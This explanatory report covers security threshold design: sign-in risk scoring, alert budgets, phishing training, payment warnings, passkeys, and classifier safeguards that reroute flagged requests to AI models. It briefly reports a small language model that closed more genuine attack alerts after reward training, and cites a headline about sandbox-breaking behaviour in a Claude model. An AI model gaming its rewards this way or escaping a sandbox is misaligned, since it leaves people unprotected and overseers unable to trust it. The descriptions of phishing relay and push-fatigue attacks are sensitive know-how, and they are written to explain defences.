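Raising the share of attackers detected from 99.00% to 99.92% adds four checks in 12 sign-ins for the typical user. At the costs used above, and treating the typical user as the average, the extra checks are worthwhile only if more than about one sign-in in 1,200 is a targeted attack. The takeovers that Telenor identified were over a hundred times rarer than that.

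Simulated attackers may also be easier to catch than real ones. At Telenor, a threshold that detected 99% of simulated targeted attackers required a check at every fourth sign-in for the typical user with 12 past sign-ins. When Wiefling and colleagues replayed the 87 real takeovers, catching 78% of them required a check at every sixth sign-in, and catching 90% required one at every sign-in.

Risk scores fall as a user's history grows, so a fixed threshold is too strict for newcomers. The Telenor study therefore also tested thresholds that vary with the number of past sign-ins. The researchers took 100,000 consecutive genuine sign-ins, removed the riskiest 5%, and fitted a curve of score against number of past sign-ins. Each user's threshold was the value of the curve at their number of past sign-ins. With these thresholds, the system detected over 99% of simulated targeted attackers and never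 checked the typical user at more than half of their sign-ins, even when users had fewer than the roughly eight past sign-ins that a fixed threshold needs.

However, the result depended on which 100,000 sign-ins the researchers used. Across different samples and types of curve, detection of targeted attackers ranged from 86% to 99.6%. They recommend the method as a starting point for administrators to adjust.

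The Telenor data ends in February 2021, and later studies focus more on proposing new methods than on measuring how much thresholds burden users. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) tested online services from the outside, because the previous such test dated from 2019, and noted that related research was hard to find. *F-RBA* (Fereidouni, Hafid and colleagues, 2024) combined a model trained across many users' devices with a personal threshold for each user, so that new users could be assessed from their first sign-ins. On real data, it detected more suspicious sign-ins than conventional anomaly detectors.

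Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication*, used an artificial copy of the Telenor data and software that learned the boundaries between low, medium and high risk. They report 99% precision and 98% recall (the share of attacks caught). After they fine-tuned the boundaries on a sample of 2 million sign-in attempts, refusals fell from 1,462 to 1,228. But at Telenor's real rate, 2 million attempts would include only about six identified takeovers, so nearly all the refusals must have involved unidentified attacks or ordinary users. The high precision probably wouldn't carry over to catching takeovers on a live service.

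### Alert budgets

If a person has to read every alert, the analysts' time may determine the threshold before the costs do. In Canale's simulated company of 200 people, signatures (rules that match single events known to be bad) found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reading those would take 48 full-time analysts.

Canale therefore ranked the alerts by score and counted how many attacks each method found before reaching a fixed number of false alerts. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, signatures found 1% of attacks. Accumulation with the strong discount for busy rules found 49% with a limit of ten.

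As a company grows, it becomes harder to detect attacks within the same budget of false alerts. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, one method's detection rate within ten false alerts a day fell from 62% to 32%, because ten times as much harmless activity could outrank each attack. A fixed threshold also can't guarantee that false alerts will stay within the budget. Canale chose thresholds using three simulated runs and applied them to seven others. The better methods averaged about ten false alerts a day, but each exceeded the budget in two to four of the seven runs.

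The security company CrowdStrike uses alert budgets in a detector for suspicious searches of a company's directory of users and computers. Attackers use these searches to map a network. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes the detector's three thresholds. The low threshold catches as many attacks as possible while averaging less than one false positive a day per customer, and the medium threshold reduces that limit to half a false positive. The high threshold minimises false positives while still catching at least 30% of attacks.

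A detector with a high false-positive rate can still fit within a budget for false alerts if it has little to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports tests of a detector for malicious Python packages. At a software company that used 584 packages, a false-positive rate of 10% produced 1.24 false alerts a day. At PyPI, the public site where developers publish Python packages, a rate of 0.1% produced 2.18 a day.

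Analyst time doesn't limit automatic responses, because nobody has to read the alert first. If the simulated company suspended an account for each of its 4,640 daily false alerts, it would make an average of 23 suspensions per employee per day. Limited analyst time protects users from a badly chosen threshold, so a company that automates the response needs to replace that protection, for example with a daily cap on automatic suspensions.

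### Guessing the costs

Operators mostly have to guess L and B. *SecureBank* (2025), a security design for banks, tries every score in a set of past cases as the threshold and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, counting a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false positive. The chosen threshold produced 34 false positives and 13 missed frauds, for a cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. The paper describes the factor of 50 as an assumption for the experiment, not a figure drawn from banks' real costs. If the scores were true probabilities, a factor of 50 would mean acting on any probability above about 2%, while the factor of 1,000 used earlier would mean acting above about 0.1%. Data on sign-ins or payments alone can't show which factor is right.

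The rewards used to train a model can also produce a bad threshold that nobody chose. Canale trained a small language model to sort alerts. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert, 0.5 for sending a real attack to an analyst, and nothing for sending a false alert to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack. With these rewards, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to an analyst whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about types of attack it hadn't seen. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but couldn't test this directly.

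In some systems, moving the threshold mainly changes how long an intruder has. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) tested software that keeps checking the user's face and locks the device when a trust score falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the software made no false lockouts in controlled phone recordings, but it locked out the genuine user in 27 of 121 recordings of everyday phone use. A more lenient threshold of 0.4 raised the average time to lock out an intruder from 9 seconds to 20. To apply the cost rule here, an operator would have to estimate how much harm an intruder could do in those 11 extra seconds.

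### Who pays for the errors

Whoever sets the threshold often doesn't bear all the costs. Suppose a wrongful block costs an employee $45 in lost work and the IT department $5 in support. If the department counts only its own $5, it will block at a risk of 0.01% instead of 0.1% and lock out many more people. The gap can be much larger at a free online service, where wrongly closing an account may cut someone off from their photos or customer contacts but costs the service almost nothing.

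A service sets its threshold too high when someone else bears most of the loss from an attack. Suppose a thief takes $50,000 from a customer through a stolen account, and the service loses only $500 in support costs and reputation. If each wrongful block costs the service $50, it will block only when the chance of theft is above 9%. Counting the customer's loss too would justify blocking at anything above 0.1%.

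One way Khadka and Das suggest measuring the cost of a check is to count the customers who give up when asked for extra proof, and price each at what that customer is worth to the company. This has a similar gap, because it leaves out everyone who puts up with the check. It also wouldn't work for employees, who can't take their business elsewhere. Surveys or records of lost working time would give a fairer figure. The cost of a wrongful block also depends heavily on how quickly someone can reverse it.

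### Attackers respond to the threshold

An operator estimates p from past attacks, but attackers change their behaviour once a threshold is in place. If a shop investigates orders above a set price, a thief can place several smaller ones. Khadka and Das warn about repeated small frauds that add up, and about attackers who work out the threshold by trial and error. They handle this by choosing the policy with the lowest cost under the worst attack pattern in a plausible range. The operator still has to decide how wide that range is, and a wider range will usually mean more checks and blocks for everyone.

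Attackers can also learn to beat the check. If they get better at persuading people to approve phone prompts, and the check stops only 50% of impostors instead of 90%, the threshold above which blocking is better than a check falls from 1% to 0.2%. A service that keeps its old threshold will keep offering checks to accounts it should now block. Attackers can exploit alert budgets too, by setting off noisy alerts to use up analysts' time.

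### Unequal error rates

If one group's normal behaviour scores higher than another's, a single threshold will wrongly flag that group more often. The best evidence comes from the Telenor study, in which people who signed in rarely faced far more checks than daily users. Wiefling and colleagues calculate that if the threshold stops 99.5% of targeted attackers for daily users, the service would have to settle for stopping 97% for people who sign in less than once a month to give both groups a similar experience. Infrequent users would then be interrupted less often, but 3% of targeted attackers would get through instead of 0.5%.

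The Telenor researchers expect people to tolerate a check once a month, but they warn that someone who faces an unexpected check after several months away may be unable to pass it. An infrequent user who fails a check may lose the account, which the number of checks per sign-in doesn't measure.

Two other studies suggest that some groups may get more false positives. One is the security testers in the *ADR* results. In the face-recognition study, 21 of the 27 false lockouts happened when part of the user's face was hard to see, so people who often cover their faces might be locked out more, though the study didn't compare groups of users.

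There is much less evidence on age, disability, income or nationality. The Telenor researchers collected no demographic data, for privacy reasons. The e-learning researchers asked some users about their age and gender but didn't report error rates for each group. People who rely on mobile data probably face more checks, because their internet addresses change more often. A service can test for some of these differences without collecting new data, by comparing how often its checks interrupt users with different devices, countries and sign-in habits.

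## Nudges, warnings and extra identity checks

When a system can't tell whether a flagged action is harmful, it can still respond mildly. The mild responses come in four kinds:

- Advice after the event follows a risky action and tries to change the next one. For example, an employee who clicks a link in a fake scam email sees a page about spotting scams.
- A warning at the moment of action appears while the person can still stop, such as just before a bank transfer.
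- An override prompt holds the action until the person gives a reason for going ahead. An employer might use one when staff email files that contain customer records.
- A step-up check asks for extra proof of identity.

Advice, warnings and override prompts only help when the genuine user is making a mistake or being deceived. A thief in a stolen account will ignore the advice and invent a reason for the override. Step-up identity checks can keep a thief out, but an account holder who is sending money to a scammer will pass them easily.

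### Advice after a risky click

The best trial of advice given after a risky action took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of results from 19,789 employees, who each received one simulated phishing email a month. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups. Anyone who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

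On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 31%. Training made almost no difference to the vacation email's success rate, which was 31% in the untrained group and between 30% and 32% in each trained group.

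One likely reason is that few people read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had been shown one but hadn't finished it. For plain-text training, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. But employees chose whether to finish, and only people who keep clicking can finish several lessons, so these comparisons are much weaker evidence than the randomised one.

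Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake scam campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw the page, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the click. The page's wording seemed to matter, because the increase largely disappeared when the page encouraged employees to report suspicious emails or explained how scams play on emotion.

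These results give some support to the "human risk" scores discussed earlier, since past clickers were about twice as likely to click again. But four in five of them didn't click on the next email, and the study counted clicks on tests, not real break-ins.

Advice has had mixed results elsewhere. *SoK* (Blessing, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a review of how people sign in to websites, reports that only about a quarter of warnings about unsafe passwords lead users to change them. In a field experiment with 325,195 credit card accounts, an Australian bank sent some customers an automatic message immediately after each high-cost transaction. BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* reports that these customers made fewer such transactions.

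Practice may work better than reminders. GASA's *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* describes a trial with 27,162 mobile-money users in Uganda, some of whom played a short audio game in which they responded to scams. Six to nine months later, those who played were losing 20% less money to fraud. Text-message reminders had no effect on users who hadn't played.

### Warnings before a payment

A warning at the moment of action is better timed, and it can also offer alternatives to going ahead. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested both features on 8,958 UK adults using a mock banking app. Each participant considered three payments, one of them a scam, and earned rewards for paying the genuine ones and avoiding the scam. The researchers randomly varied the app, with some versions showing warnings mainly for payments that looked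 risky and some adding prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

| Version of the app | Paid the scammer | Genuine payments completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings and buttons | 10% | about 43% |
| Risk-based warnings | no significant change | 65% |
| Risk-based warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |

Better targeting alone removed needless warnings from genuine payments, and people completed more of them, but it didn't stop scams. The buttons accounted for most of the reduction in scam payments, possibly because many participants already had doubts and needed an easy way to act on them. Messages that stressed how much money the person could lose had a much smaller effect, cutting scam payments by about 18% of their original rate.

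A third of the payments in the experiment were scams, far more than in real life. Fraud affects about one transaction in 10,000, according to Silicon Republic's summary of figures from Ireland's central bank. If the best version of the app had the same effects at that rate, customers would cancel or postpone almost 4,000 genuine payments for every scam it stopped. If a risk score first narrowed the payments down to a group in which one in 100 was a scam, that number would fall to about 39. The researchers think they overestimated the harm to genuine payments, because they told participants that some requests might be fake. Even so, a bank wouldn't want to show these buttons to everyone.

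There is less real-world evidence. For *Mental States* (2022), Wen, Xu and colleagues, a team that included staff of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, interviewed scam victims and used what they learned to redesign pop-up warnings. In a live test, more people heeded the new warnings. The interviews also suggested that warnings fail because the victim may have formed a relationship with the scammer by the time the pop-up appears, so an impersonal message from a payment company has to compete with a "new friend". *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), which tested spoken warnings on scam phone calls, also found a benefit, but it covered only the first step, in which the caller asks the person to press a key.

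Some of the most impressive figures on warnings come only from the companies that issue them. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) says that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned $48.5 million in payments after seeing an alert. There was no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show how much fraud the alerts prevented. Some customers would have changed their minds anyway, and some of the abandoned payments were probably genuine.

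Trials of workplace warnings are even rarer. *The Phishing Funnel Model* (2021), by Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, describes one that predicted how likely each employee was to fall for a given scam website and used the prediction to decide when to warn them. In a three-month field study, employees warned this way interacted with fewer scam sites than colleagues who saw standard warnings. This is close to what a risk-triggered nudge is supposed to do, and the result is more promising than the one from San Diego.

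### Asking for a reason

An override prompt adds a small step to a warning. The user has to type a justification, which gives the employer a record to review. The justification also restores the estimate of need that commercial systems largely dropped from McGraw's model. For example, an engineer might type "customer's site is down, sending logs", which is information that risk scores don't contain.

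Companies that sell data-loss prevention software promote prompts that ask users for a reason, but no published trial appears to show that these prevent more harm than a plain warning. *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (Li and Meng, 2023) describes what may be the nearest test, a trial planned on a large Chinese payment platform. It was to compare five responses, with about 30,000 users each, including a block that lifts once the user confirms and verifies a series of details and a waiting period of typically 15 minutes. The trial's public registration includes no results.

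Override prompts are likely to achieve less than vendors suggest, for two reasons. People in a hurry can type "work" or a single full stop as their reason, and if the system accepts it, they will learn to do so every time. In a scam, the scammer can also tell the victim what to type. A reviewer who reads the reasons later may catch both problems, but only after the file or the money has gone.

### How people stop noticing warnings

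Most quantitative studies find that users dismiss security notices more than they should, according to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. One explanation is habituation, which means that people respond less to a warning after seeing it often. Another is that people misunderstand the warning, in which case showing it less often won't make it clearer.

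In the payment experiment, messages about losing money reduced scam payments overall, but they no longer had a significant effect when the scam was the third payment. The cancel and postpone buttons still worked then, cutting scam payments by 94%. Habituation may not fully explain why the messages' effect faded. Participants with the ordinary app also became more careful, with 27% paying the scammer when the scam came first and 18% when it came third, so there were fewer mistakes left to prevent.

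In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites, they continued past 70% in Chrome but only a third in Firefox. The difference may be partly because Firefox remembered by default which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning. The two browsers' warnings also looked different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from users getting used to repeated warnings.

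Other results are evidence against fatigue. At UC San Diego Health, employees completed 23% of first training sessions and 24% of later ones, which suggests that they ignored the training from the start rather than growing tired of it. In the payment experiment, some participants had a less accurate version of the risk-based app that also flagged genuine payments. They completed about 3 percentage points fewer genuine payments, but they were no more likely to pay the scammer. Neither result is strong evidence of how someone would respond after seeing the same pop-up every week for a year.

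If habituation does build up over months, a low threshold can make a warning system less effective even though it flags more mistakes. Suppose a warning initially stops half of the employees who are about to email a confidential file to the wrong person, and each false warning reduces its effect by 5%. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
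| Risky emails that trigger a warning | 70% | 95% |
| False warnings per employee | 4 a year | 52 a year |
| Risky emails stopped at the start | 35% | 48% |
| Risky emails stopped after a year | 29% | 3% |

The low threshold looks better in a short pilot but falls behind after about seven weeks, so an employer who tested it for a month would choose the wrong setting. An employee who has learned to dismiss the pop-up will also dismiss it in the clearest cases, when the score is very high. A false warning therefore does more harm than wasting the few seconds it takes to close, and a threshold based only on those seconds will be too low.

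A system can slow the loss of attention to warnings by reserving its most prominent warning for the highest scores, or by not repeating one that the user has already considered. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of real-time warnings for people using ChatGPT and Claude, recommends cutting redundant warnings and letting users control how often they appear. It also calls for longer field tests to find out whether these changes preserve attention once the novelty wears off.

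### What extra identity checks stop

A step-up check doesn't depend on persuading anyone, so its success is easier to measure. The classic figures come from Google. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues examined over 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google's summary of the research gave these shares of attacks stopped:

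| Check | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Questions about the account, such as where the user last signed in, were much weaker. The worst stopped only 10% of attacks that began with phishing, presumably because attackers could look up the answers or trick victims into revealing them.

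In a sample of 1.2 million genuine users, 52% failed to sign in when first challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. At that rate, a service that challenged a million genuine users would leave 30,000 locked out, at least for a while. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it.

The 2019 figures probably overstate what codes and phone approvals stop today, because attackers have adapted. To get around a code, an attacker sends the victim to a fake sign-in page that relays everything to the real one. The victim types in a password, the real service sends a code, and the victim types that into the fake page too. The attacker's software passes the code on before it expires and keeps the session token that the service sends back, so the attacker is signed in.

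An attacker who has the password can trigger one phone approval request after another until the victim taps "approve", by mistake or to make the requests stop. Uber reported that an attacker got into its systems in September 2022 after a contractor who had received repeated requests accepted one. To counter this, Microsoft made number matching compulsory for approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. The user has to type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone, which prevents approval by an absent-minded tap. Number matching doesn't help much against a caller posing as IT support, who can read the number out, or a fake sign-in page, which can display it.

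Passkeys solve the relay problem more thoroughly. A passkey is a secret key that the user's device stores and the user unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. When the user signs in, the device uses the key to sign a one-off challenge from the website. Each key belongs to one site, so the device won't use it to sign in to a fake site, however convincing the site looks. Blessing and colleagues report that users had set up passkeys on over 400 million Google accounts by May 2024.

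The weak point then moves to account recovery. People lose phones, so services need another way to let them in, and anything that makes recovery easier for the user also makes it easier for an attacker. Apple and Google reduce lockouts by copying passkeys to the user's cloud account, but the passkeys are then only as safe as that account. If a service offers a passkey but also accepts a text-message code from anyone who says they have lost their phone, attackers will use the code instead.

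This matters especially in risk-triggered systems, where passing a check can clear the risk, as the phone approval did in the opening example. A safer policy would let a phone approval clear a medium risk but require a passkey or security key to clear a high one. With the costs from the previous section, once the chance of compromise exceeds about 0.4%, blocking the user is better than using a text-message check that stops 76% of attackers. For a check that stops 90%, the threshold is 1%.

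### The case for and against nudges

Supporters of nudges argue that they are cheap, easy to reverse and leave people free to choose. Someone flagged by mistake loses a few seconds instead of a day's work, and a user with information the system lacks can carry on. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review of scams in which victims send the money themselves, adds that digital prompts are easy to introduce widely and target at the people most at risk.

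According to the same review, some nudges have had only small effects, and there is relatively little research on whether measures against fraud work outside experiments. Small effects are typical of nudges that only give people information. The cancel and postpone buttons, which changed what was easy to do, had a large effect. This is a better defence of nudges than the usual one, that a measure requiring little time or effort only needs to achieve a little. The usual defence is reasonable for a single line of text before a bank transfer, but less so for phishing training, which Ho and colleagues consider unlikely to be worth the considerable time and effort it takes.

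Privacy is a harder problem. Software has to watch what employees do to warn them at the right moment, and a well-timed nudge may need more monitoring than a crude block. Half of the 41 studies of mobile sign-in reviewed by Podapati and colleagues raised concerns about tracking behaviour. It would help to run the analysis on the employee's own device and discard the results, or to promise not to use them for discipline. UC San Diego Health, for example, assured staff that their performance in its phishing tests would not affect their employment. Employers do the opposite when they feed clicks from such tests into a human risk score and then cut people's access.

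Nudges can also shift blame to the people who receive them. Employees at UC San Diego Health were told to "Be a Human Firewall", yet 56% of them clicked on at least one simulated phishing email in eight months. When most of the workforce makes the same mistake, individual carelessness is a poor explanation. Supporters can fairly answer that an employer can use warnings and also filter email or require passkeys, but there is a risk that it will use warnings as a cheap substitute for those protections.

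British banks offer a comparison. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse eligible customers who are tricked into sending money to scammers. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the regulator, reports that losses from these scams over the UK's main instant payment system then fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year. Some banks had warned that customers would become careless if they expected refunds. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says there is no evidence of this, though Which? is a consumer group that campaigned for stronger protections. The result suggests that making banks pay for fraud can prevent losses that warning customers may not.

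A bank that pays for fraud but not for its customers' wasted time has a reason to warn and delay too many people. Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026) caution in *Authorised Payment Fraud* that too much friction can put people off formal financial services altogether. They suggest that governments judge anti-fraud measures by their effects on consumers as well as by the money saved.

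## Partial restrictions and how they expire

Under a partial restriction, an employee may still be able to read and edit files but not copy them to a USB stick, or a programmer may keep using an AI service but get answers from a weaker model. People can carry on with most of their work, so companies can justify these limits on weaker evidence than a lockout needs. However, a partial restriction needs a good rule for when it ends, because someone who has lost one ability may put up with it for weeks instead of phoning the IT department within minutes, as someone who can't sign in will.

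### From activity to a risk level

Microsoft Purview Adaptive Protection is software for employers worried about staff leaking or stealing data. It gives employees who do risky things one of three risk levels (minor, moderate or elevated), and other Microsoft products then tighten or relax restrictions on them. Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* explains the rules.

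The software combines a day's activity of one kind into an "insight" and rates its severity. If an employee downloads ten files from a company site in one day and the software rates this as high severity, that counts as one insight, not ten. High severity means a risk score between 67 and 100, and the score rises when someone does more than they usually do. Some insights cover a sequence of linked steps, such as downloading files and then sending them outside the company.

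Microsoft offers a quick set-up with ready-made conditions:

| Level | Condition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | One high-severity activity | Audit |
| Moderate | Two high-severity activities | Audit |
| Elevated | Three high-severity sequences that move data out | Block |

An audit records the action but lets it go ahead. Microsoft suggests showing tips about handling sensitive data to people at the two lower levels, but an administrator has to add those. The block applies to email, Teams messages and the employee's devices, and the administrator can let the employee override it. When an employee at the elevated level deletes something from company storage or email, the software also keeps a copy for 120 days. This stops a thief from destroying evidence and barely affects an honest employee.

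The look-back is how far into the past the software searches for activity that meets a condition, and the duration is how long a level stays once assigned. Both are seven days by default, and an administrator can set either to between five and 30 days. If an employee meets the condition again while at a level, the software extends the duration.

A level ends early if an analyst dismisses the alert behind it, closes the case or ends the level by hand. Administrators can switch off the link between alerts and levels, but then an employee may stay restricted after someone has decided the alert was harmless.

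### Two weeks in one employee's account

In a hypothetical case, an employee who manages a client's account is returning the client's files at the end of a contract, with her employer's approval. The company uses the quick set-up and has turned blocking on.

| Day | What happens | Level afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 1 | She emails 40 files to the client | Minor |
| Tuesday 2 | She copies more files to a USB stick | Moderate |
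| Wednesday 3 and Thursday 4 | Each day she downloads a batch and uploads it to the client's storage, which makes two sequences | Moderate |
| Friday 5 | She does the same again, which makes a third sequence | Elevated, until Friday 12 |
| Monday 8 | She sends a batch that the blocking rule doesn't cover, which makes a fourth sequence | Elevated, until at least Monday 15 |
| Thursday 11 | An analyst phones her manager and dismisses the alert | None |

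She reached the elevated level after three sequences, and only one more on Monday 8 kept her there because the first three were still within the look-back. Microsoft says that new activity extends the level "for the defined number of days", which could mean seven days from the new activity (Monday 15) or seven days from the old end date (Friday 19).

The analyst's phone call cut the wrongful restriction to six days. Without it, the block would have lasted at least ten days, or about a month if the company had set the duration to 30 days. Microsoft warns that a risk level ended manually returns if the software detects a new triggering event, so she could be blocked again if she finishes the handover the next day.

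The block would also have achieved little against a real thief, because the woman in the example had moved files out of the company on five days before the software stopped anything.

Microsoft's quick set-up starts its blocking rules in test mode, where they only record what they would have blocked. The set-up covers every employee and uses default conditions that the company hasn't tested, so immediate blocking might stop a whole team of account managers from doing their jobs. A harsher rule, which would shut employees at the elevated risk level out of Microsoft's office applications, also starts in report-only mode. After a few weeks, the administrator can see how many people reach each level and adjust the conditions.

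Test mode is better at measuring how often the software would block someone than how often that block would be a mistake. The software doesn't stop anyone, so nobody complains, and the company learns that the handover was legitimate only if someone investigates it.

### Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting a limit

Suppose a service restricts an account when its risk score reaches 0.7 and lifts the restriction as soon as the score drops below 0.7. Like the accumulating score described earlier, this score halves every six hours, and each new signal moves it part of the way to 1.

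Two suspicious signals raise the score to 0.75, which triggers the restriction. After 36 minutes, the score falls below 0.7 and the restriction ends. Four minutes later, a trivial signal with a weight of 0.05 raises the score from 0.69 to 0.71, and the restriction returns for about seven minutes. On a busy account, this could happen several times an hour. The user would see a feature fail, work and fail again for no visible reason, perhaps halfway through a task.

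The remedy is to lift the restriction at a lower score than the one that imposes it. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't switch on and off every minute. If the service lifts the restriction only at 0.35, a score of 0.75 takes about six and a half hours to fall that far. A trivial signal during that time makes the wait slightly longer but doesn't switch the restriction on or off.

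However, a harmless user now waits six and a half hours instead of 36 minutes. To prevent flickering, the gap only needs to be wider than the score's normal fluctuations. A service that expects intruders to stay inactive for a while may have reason to make it even wider.

A fixed duration like Purview's also stops restrictions from repeatedly switching on and off, and it is easier to explain because the employer can give the employee an end date. But it ignores how quickly the evidence loses relevance. Either way, a quiet period under restriction is weak evidence that someone is harmless, because the restriction prevents much of the behaviour that would show otherwise.

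### OpenAI's limits on its models

AI companies need partial restrictions because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the software or break into it. Companies sort such requests with classifiers, automated systems that check requests and answers for signs of risk.

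In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. When classifiers flagged traffic as high-risk, OpenAI sent it to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at this kind of work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said this would affect a very small portion of traffic, but would sometimes catch legitimate work or work unrelated to security. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a verification scheme. OpenAI also planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

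With GPT-5.6, later in the year, a flagged request instead waited while another automated check ran. If the answer passed, it continued. Otherwise, the user saw a message that the content couldn't be shown. OpenAI also let users retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model.

Limits could still apply to whole accounts. If many of an account's recent requests looked risky, that could trigger checks on every request it made to the two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. Someone who had been testing their company's defences might therefore wait longer for help with a spreadsheet later that day.

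These account-level checks end once the account's recent activity no longer looks risky enough to require them and a temporary period has run out. New activity that looks risky can extend the period, so it has no fixed length. This is reasonable for someone who had one unusual week, but a security tester makes requests that look risky every day, so the limit could last as long as the job does. Marking a response as a mistake doesn't remove the checks, though users can contact OpenAI support.

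By November 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 and was using a mixture of these responses. According to its help page, safety systems may block, slow or reroute a request, and the model may also decline to help. For developers building on OpenAI's models, *Cybersecurity checks* adds that crossing certain thresholds can temporarily limit access to a model during a review. The stakes have also risen, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

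### Claude Fable's fallback models

Anthropic's equivalent switches models for a conversation instead of slowing down an account. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable, an older Claude model answers it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, the current version, sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

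Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the previous two versions in detail. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger the switch. There is no timer, so the older model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable again, which they can do at any time. However, the flagged request is still in the conversation and may trigger another switch. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

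Anthropic deliberately flags some requests that it believes are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The rule from the section on thresholds explains why a company might do this. Helping an attacker could do enormous harm, so blocking becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of misuse. Sending flagged requests to the older model lowers that probability further, because a user flagged by mistake still gets a useful answer.

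The switch seems to reduce programming performance only modestly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives results for Fable 5.1 and for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. On a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, so the safeguards seem to have blocked about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise complete. Biologists were affected much more, since Anthropic didn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research at all.

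### How often the limits catch harmless work

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It has since reported several changes:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| July | A new cybersecurity classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming |
| August | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% |
| September | Cybersecurity interventions per session fall by about 60% |
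| November | Cybersecurity blocks fall by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% |

If these figures are comparable, the cybersecurity safeguards now intervene about a sixth as often as they did just before September, and the biology safeguards less than a tenth as often as they did at launch. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways and on different products.

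These figures don't measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag. Some of the fall in September happened because Anthropic changed its rules to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. The classifiers can therefore intervene less often without getting better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

Because attacks are rare, even a trigger rate below 5% can mean that nearly all flags are wrong. If one session in 10,000 involved an attack and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless.

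Anthropic's billing rules imply that its cybersecurity classifiers have a higher false-positive rate than its biology classifiers. Customers pay for requests that the biology classifiers block before any answer appears, but not for those that the cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage. Anthropic says it charges for biology and two other categories because their false-positive rates are the lowest.

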